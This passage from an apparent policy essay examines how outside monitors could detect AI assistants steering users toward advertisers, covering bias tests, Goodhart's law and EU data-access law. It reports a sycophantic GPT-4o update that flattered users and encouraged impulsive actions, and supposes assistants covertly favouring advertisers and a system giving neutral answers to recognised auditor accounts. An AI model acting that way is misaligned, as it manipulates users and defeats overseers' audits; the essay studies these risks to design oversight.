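A shift toward Garmin could have a harmless cause. Garmin may have released a better watch, or the assistant may have become better at matching watches to runners. Either would increase recommendations and visits, just as a secret payment would.

Ibrahim and Zaki show how an independent record of quality can help. They asked models for doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and checked the names against government registries. When one model answered without searching the web, the advisory firms it recommended were up to 3.6 times as likely as registered firms in general to have disclosed misconduct. When it could search, the firms it recommended were less likely than average to have disclosed any. If a provider turned search on, visitors would shift toward firms with clean records. A monitor who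 saw only the visits might suspect favoritism, but could learn from the registry that the advice had improved.

Search also made the model's recommendations more likely to be real. With search, 63.9% of the doctors it named matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 10.8% without it. This kind of check relies on a government registry, which doesn't exist for products such as running watches. Popularity is a poor substitute for quality. The restaurants that the models recommended had three to five times as many reviews as a typical restaurant, but their ratings were at most a tenth of a star higher.

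Economists have faced the same problem with online shops that rank their own products. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call a ranking biased if a different order could make customers better off without making sellers as a group worse off, or the reverse. They compare two tests for this:

- The first asks whether the shop ranks its own products higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. It can give the wrong answer if customers care about something that the researcher can't see.
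- The second compares sales of products that the shop gave the same rank. If its own products sell less well than others in the same position, it has probably ranked them too high.

Reimers and Waldfogel prefer the second test because it accounts for everything customers care about, including features researchers did not record. The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results for Amazon, Expedia and Spotify. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (2026) also favors tests based on outcomes, because they check whether a platform would give a comparable product from another company the same position.

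The second test gives monitors a good reason to collect downstream telemetry, which can provide evidence that an output audit can't. Suppose an assistant recommends advertisers and other brands equally warmly, but a recommendation raises visits by 1.5 points for advertisers and 2.4 points for the others. The assistant has probably been recommending advertisers to people who are less suited to them.

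However, the test depends on an assumption that is much safer for a list than for a conversation. In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, the value of product $j$ to customer $i$ is

$$u_{ij}=\delta_j+\gamma r_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the product's general appeal, $r_j$ is its rank, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the customer's own taste. The number $\gamma$, the effect of moving down one place, is the same for every product. An assistant can describe one watch more persuasively than another, so $\gamma$ may differ between them. If it pushes advertisers harder, their visits per recommendation could match or exceed everyone else's, and the test would find nothing wrong. A monitor would have to compare recommendations with similar wording, or use an experiment.

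Returns and regrets may not reveal steering either. When Salvi and colleagues let participants trade their book for a dollar, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no statistically significant difference between those a chatbot had tried to persuade and those it hadn't. A shop that looked only at its return rate could easily have concluded that nobody had been steered.

### When a signal becomes a target

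A measure can lose its value once someone tries to improve their score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a regulator judged a provider by visits to advertisers' websites, the provider could let people buy from advertisers inside the chat, and visits would fall while the assistant kept steering people. If a provider trained its assistant to produce more purchases, the assistant might learn to give better advice or to pressure people.

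OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

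Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Thumbs ratings were among the measures it used in such tests, so they were part of both the training target and the tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

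This is one company's account of one update that combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. But Sharma and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Users who showed signs of regretting what they had done approved less often than usual, but those who had adopted a false belief still approved more often than usual, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

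The main remedy is to keep at least one measure out of training. For example, OpenAI could reward a model for good ratings but base the decision to release it partly on tests not used in training. Outside monitors could change their questions regularly and keep the next set secret.

A provider would find it harder to hide steering from downstream telemetry than from an audit. It might recognize an auditor's accounts, which ask hundreds of questions about watches and never buy one, and give them neutral answers. Panel members would be much harder to identify because they use the assistant like everyone else.

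## Who could run such oversight, and with what legal powers

Anyone with an account can audit ChatGPT's answers, but finding out what people did after reading them requires records that belong to several other companies. An outsider can buy some of these records, ask volunteers for others and, in the EU, use the law to obtain a few. The last column of the table refers to the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services that gives researchers a right to data from the very largest ones.

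| Who has the records | What they cover | For sale? | From volunteers | Under the DSA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's provider | Conversations, clicks on links | No | Exported chat histories | For ChatGPT, from January 2027 |
| Browser and extension makers | Pages opened | Sometimes | Browsing histories | No |
| Search engines | Searches, clicks on results | Mostly not | Exported search histories | For the largest, such as Google |
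| Shops | Visits, orders | Sometimes, through analytics companies | Order histories | For the largest, such as Amazon |
| Panel companies | Browsing and, in joined panels, conversations | Yes | Members are already volunteers | No |

A legal right to data matters because companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author for a British taskforce that concluded researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Anthropic's arrangement with three outside research groups is also voluntary.

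### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, averaged over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). That was about a third more than the figure six months earlier, which *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives as 120.4 million.

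OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to:

- assess the "systemic risks" ChatGPT creates, such as harm to elections, public security, minors or fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce them;
- pay for an independent audit at least once a year;
- give data to regulators and to researchers whom a regulator has approved.

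The law firm Slaughter and May says that OpenAI must assess the risks every year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical effect on them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

Very large services that show advertisements must also publish an archive of them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect this to apply to ChatGPT. The archive could be the most useful part of the designation for detecting steering, because it would supply the advertisers' names and advertisement dates that a monitor needs to choose a hypothesis in advance. OpenAI has stated that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders could use the archive to check this.

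The risk assessments may be less helpful. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports that other companies have published as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and the outlet that published the article built a searchable library to make them easier to use. Each company also writes its own assessment and pays the auditor who checks it.

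### Do the duties cover the whole chatbot?

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. But ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching.

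Stan (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, writing in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, notes that the Commission relied on the number of people using search but designated "ChatGPT" as a whole. He considers it an open question whether the duties cover only the features that resemble a search engine.

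A narrow reading would be hard to apply to product recommendations. ChatGPT usually determines automatically whether to search, so the same question about running watches might trigger a search one day and not the next. In the Semrush data, it used search for 34.5% of queries, so a narrow reading would leave about two-thirds outside the law. OpenAI could shrink the covered share further by making the model search less often. The uncovered answers might also need more scrutiny than the covered ones, since Ibrahim and Zaki found that a model recommended financial advisers with worse records when it could not search.

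Lorente and Gardhouse argue for a broad reading, reasoning that a model answering from its training data meets the same need as a search engine. This reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording, because such a model doesn't search any websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could instead count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its service, which would have a similar result. Their argument seems stronger because it doesn't stretch the definition of a search engine.

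Even a broad reading of the law would cover only ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot designated under it. Researchers can't use the law to get matching data on Claude or the Gemini app. That rules out comparisons like the one Shi and colleagues made between ChatGPT and Gemini households, unless other providers cooperate.

OpenAI also has duties under the EU's AI Act. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists risk management, transparency and technical documentation, depending on how the Act classifies a model. It treats researchers' access to data as an addition under the DSA. Bassini also thinks the DSA designation fills a gap, because no earlier rule required a company to assess and reduce systemic risks in the chatbot itself.

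### A researcher's request, step by step

Suppose a researcher at a Dutch university suspects that ChatGPT recommends companies more often after they start advertising. Article 40 of the DSA lets her ask for OpenAI's internal data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on the request. The procedure below follows the regulator's guide, *Article 40 DSA* (2025), and the European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025).

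1. **Application.** She applies through an EU website, either to the Dutch regulator, which gives an initial opinion, or directly to the Irish one. She must show that she works for a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data safe. She must also show that she needs this particular data to study a systemic risk, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
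2. **Decision.** The Irish regulator normally has 80 working days. If it approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the dates and the method of access.
3. **Objection.** OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then has 15 days to rule.
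4. **Mediation.** If OpenAI disagrees with the ruling, it has 5 working days to propose mediation at its own expense. The two sides then have 20 working days to choose a mediator and start, and up to 40 more to reach an agreement. The regulator can decline to take part.
5. **Access.** She receives a copy of the data or analyzes them on a secure system that she can't copy them from.

If OpenAI used every stage, the process would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. An application in the first week of January 2027 would then produce data in late August, assuming the regulator needed no extra time and nobody went to court.

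In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe requesting TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the website opened, and the Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. They couldn't prove that they were university researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

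Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi's application was rejected, but later applicants have more guidance than they had, so that rejection may be weak evidence of how a careful application would fare in 2027.

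### Could a researcher demand clicks and purchases?

Researchers seem able to request data on clicks inside ChatGPT. Coimisiún na Meán states that they may request any type of data that meets the conditions. The European Commission's examples include individual users' engagement histories, the price advertisers pay per click, results of randomized tests of new features, and the prices and quantities of goods a company sells or helps to sell. These would plausibly cover orders placed through ChatGPT. If OpenAI tested the brand links of May 2026 on a random group of users before releasing them, a researcher could ask for the results. But Article 40 gives access only to data a company already has, so she couldn't make OpenAI run a new experiment.

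Later searches and visits are harder for a regulator to get, because OpenAI doesn't have most of them and could object on that ground. The regulator would probably have to accept the objection. Sales data may be an exception, since some advertisers may report sales to OpenAI so that its bidding software can find more buyers.

Each application covers only one service, so the researcher could apply separately for search data from Google and order data from Amazon. The rules allow researchers to combine data from different sources. But matching individuals across companies would require something like a shared email address, and a regulator would have good privacy reasons to refuse. Weekly totals by country would be safer. She could use them to compare how often ChatGPT recommended Garmin with how often people searched for it, but a popular new watch could raise both numbers.

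In the week the rules took effect, the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch requested click data showing how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay to read the AI Overview. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only the filing of the request. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the group was already using its access, so the regulator may have approved the request by then.

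Two legal uncertainties could still block a study of steering:

- **What counts as data.** The DSA never defines the term. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer only predefined, anonymized totals. A count of brand mentions wouldn't show how warmly ChatGPT described each brand, which had a large effect in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues.
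- **What counts as a systemic risk.** The DSA includes consumer protection among the fundamental rights at stake. Hidden favoritism toward advertisers across millions of conversations could qualify, but a shift from one watchmaker to another probably would not.

Article 40 is also poorly suited to continuous monitoring. Access ends on a fixed date, and researchers must apply again to extend it, add a colleague or run a second study. They can't show the data to peer reviewers, which makes mistakes harder to catch. OpenAI would also learn the study's topic from the request, which the regulator summarizes online, and could then change ChatGPT's behavior. Data from before the request would therefore be the best evidence.

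### Data that competition authorities can order companies to share

The July 2026 decision requires Google to give rival search engines anonymized records of searches and clicks, including where each result appeared on the page. PPC Land notes that the decision specifies how Google must comply with the Digital Markets Act but doesn't find that Google broke the law.

A university or consumer group can't get these data. According to the European Commission, a recipient must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. OpenAI might qualify, but an outsider trying to monitor ChatGPT would not. Recipients also can't pass the data to anyone else, so a rival that noticed something suspicious couldn't give the records to a researcher.

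North Star Inbound's *What you will (and won't) get in Google's AI Search reporting*, a marketing newsletter, reports that the UK's competition authority requires Google to tell British publishers how often its AI search features show their pages and how often people click. Google must also label the resulting visits so that publishers can recognize them. The authority rejected requests for conversion rates and for separate figures on AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google has nine months to make the changes, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*.

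The British order shows that a regulator can require better referral data without anyone handing over conversations. A similar order for ChatGPT could make clicks from it much easier to count, though it wouldn't help count people who remember a name from a chat and search for it later.

### Academic panels and data donation

Researchers can avoid depending on companies by asking users for their data. The National Internet Observatory, which Northeastern University in Boston runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation, recruits volunteers to install software that records what they see and do online. Unlike Scrunch AI or Similarweb, it doesn't sell to brands. To study steering, a panel like this would have to record the text of assistants' answers as well as the websites people visit.

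Data donation lets researchers study people's behavior without recording it continuously. Many companies let people download their own data, and EU privacy law gives them a right to a copy. A volunteer could download their ChatGPT conversations, Google searches and shop orders, then give researchers the relevant parts. Software on the volunteer's computer could find the product recommendations and delete everything else before sending anything.

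Donated data would fill two large gaps in the desktop panels. A ChatGPT history includes conversations from the phone app, and it can cover months before the study began. Researchers could look back at the weeks around the link change of May 2026, even if they had the idea a year later. But a history doesn't include chats the person has deleted, and Google can't export searches it never saved. Downloading several files also takes effort, so the people who finish may be unusually patient or interested in technology.

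### Conflicts of interest

Measurement companies already have much of the data that a monitor would need, but their customers are brands that want assistants to recommend them. If a measurement company found that ChatGPT unfairly favored a customer, neither the company nor the customer would gain by publishing the finding. They would have more reason to speak up if ChatGPT treated the customer badly. The lack of public warnings from these companies is therefore weak evidence that assistants treat brands fairly. Several of these companies also sell help with getting recommended, so they may have caused some of the changes they measure.

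Coimisiún na Meán states that applicants under Article 40 must show they are independent, and that disclosing a commercial interest isn't enough. This would probably exclude analysts at Scrunch AI and Similarweb. It might also exclude Kaiser, who works for the company that supplied the data for the study of 973 online shops, even though that study reported results unfavorable to ChatGPT. The rule reduces bias but excludes some of the people who understand the data best.

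Providers have an advantage because they choose what to record and how long to keep it. Under the European Commission's rules, very large services must publish a catalogue of their data. Researchers may also ask for data that isn't in the catalogue, but they can't easily request a log they don't know exists. The regulator can check a provider's claim that it lacks the data, but it can't recover conversations the provider has deleted.

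If a regulator kept its own collection of conversations and browsing records, a government could search it for people who had asked about protests or abortions, and hackers could steal it. Article 40 avoids this danger because neither the Irish regulator nor the Commission stores the data that researchers use. A secure system run by the provider must log researchers' access, so the provider might learn which companies they were checking. The rules also allow an independent operator, which would be better for investigations of steering.

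### The case for and against a standing public panel

A publicly funded panel could record volunteers' conversations and later browsing year-round and publish the results on a fixed schedule. Suppose it had 10,000 members who each had ten conversations a week with ChatGPT. If 2% of those conversations asked for a recommendation, the panel would record 2,000 requests a week, and if a quarter of those were suitable for a given study, the study would have 500 a week. At that rate, reaching the sample sizes worked out earlier would take the following times.

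| Aim | Suitable requests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 30% to 40% in recommendations of named advertisers | 353 in each period | 5 days for each period |
| Detect the resulting rise in visits | 103,000 in each period | 4 years for each period |
| Run an experiment on whether recommendations cause visits | 2,200–10,200 in total | 1–5 months |

Such a panel could quickly detect a change in ChatGPT's answers but would be nearly useless for detecting the same change in people's visits. The estimated detection times are also optimistic, because many of the requests would come from the same people.

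Audits can detect the first kind of change for much less money than a panel can. Paying each panel member $10 a month would cost $1.2 million a year, before staff and security. Asking 353 audit questions a week would cost about $1,450 a year at the price Ibrahim and Zaki paid. The panel would also gather very sensitive records in one place, and its volunteers might not represent the public.

The case for the panel therefore depends on what audits can't do. The panel would record the answers real users get. Their questions, with personal details carefully removed, could also make audits more realistic. Most importantly, experiments could hide links or brand names at random from consenting members, which would measure influence directly. No existing commercial panel appears to have run such an experiment with a public assistant.

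A university group could begin to provide these benefits with one experiment lasting a few months, without a permanent panel of 10,000 people. It could delete the raw records afterward and use the results to decide whether a larger panel is worth the cost and the risk to privacy. If the panel became permanent, a national statistics office might be a better host than the regulator that enforces the DSA. Statistics offices in many countries already collect household spending diaries under strict confidentiality laws, and people may be more willing to share their conversations with an organization that can't fine or prosecute anyone over what it finds.
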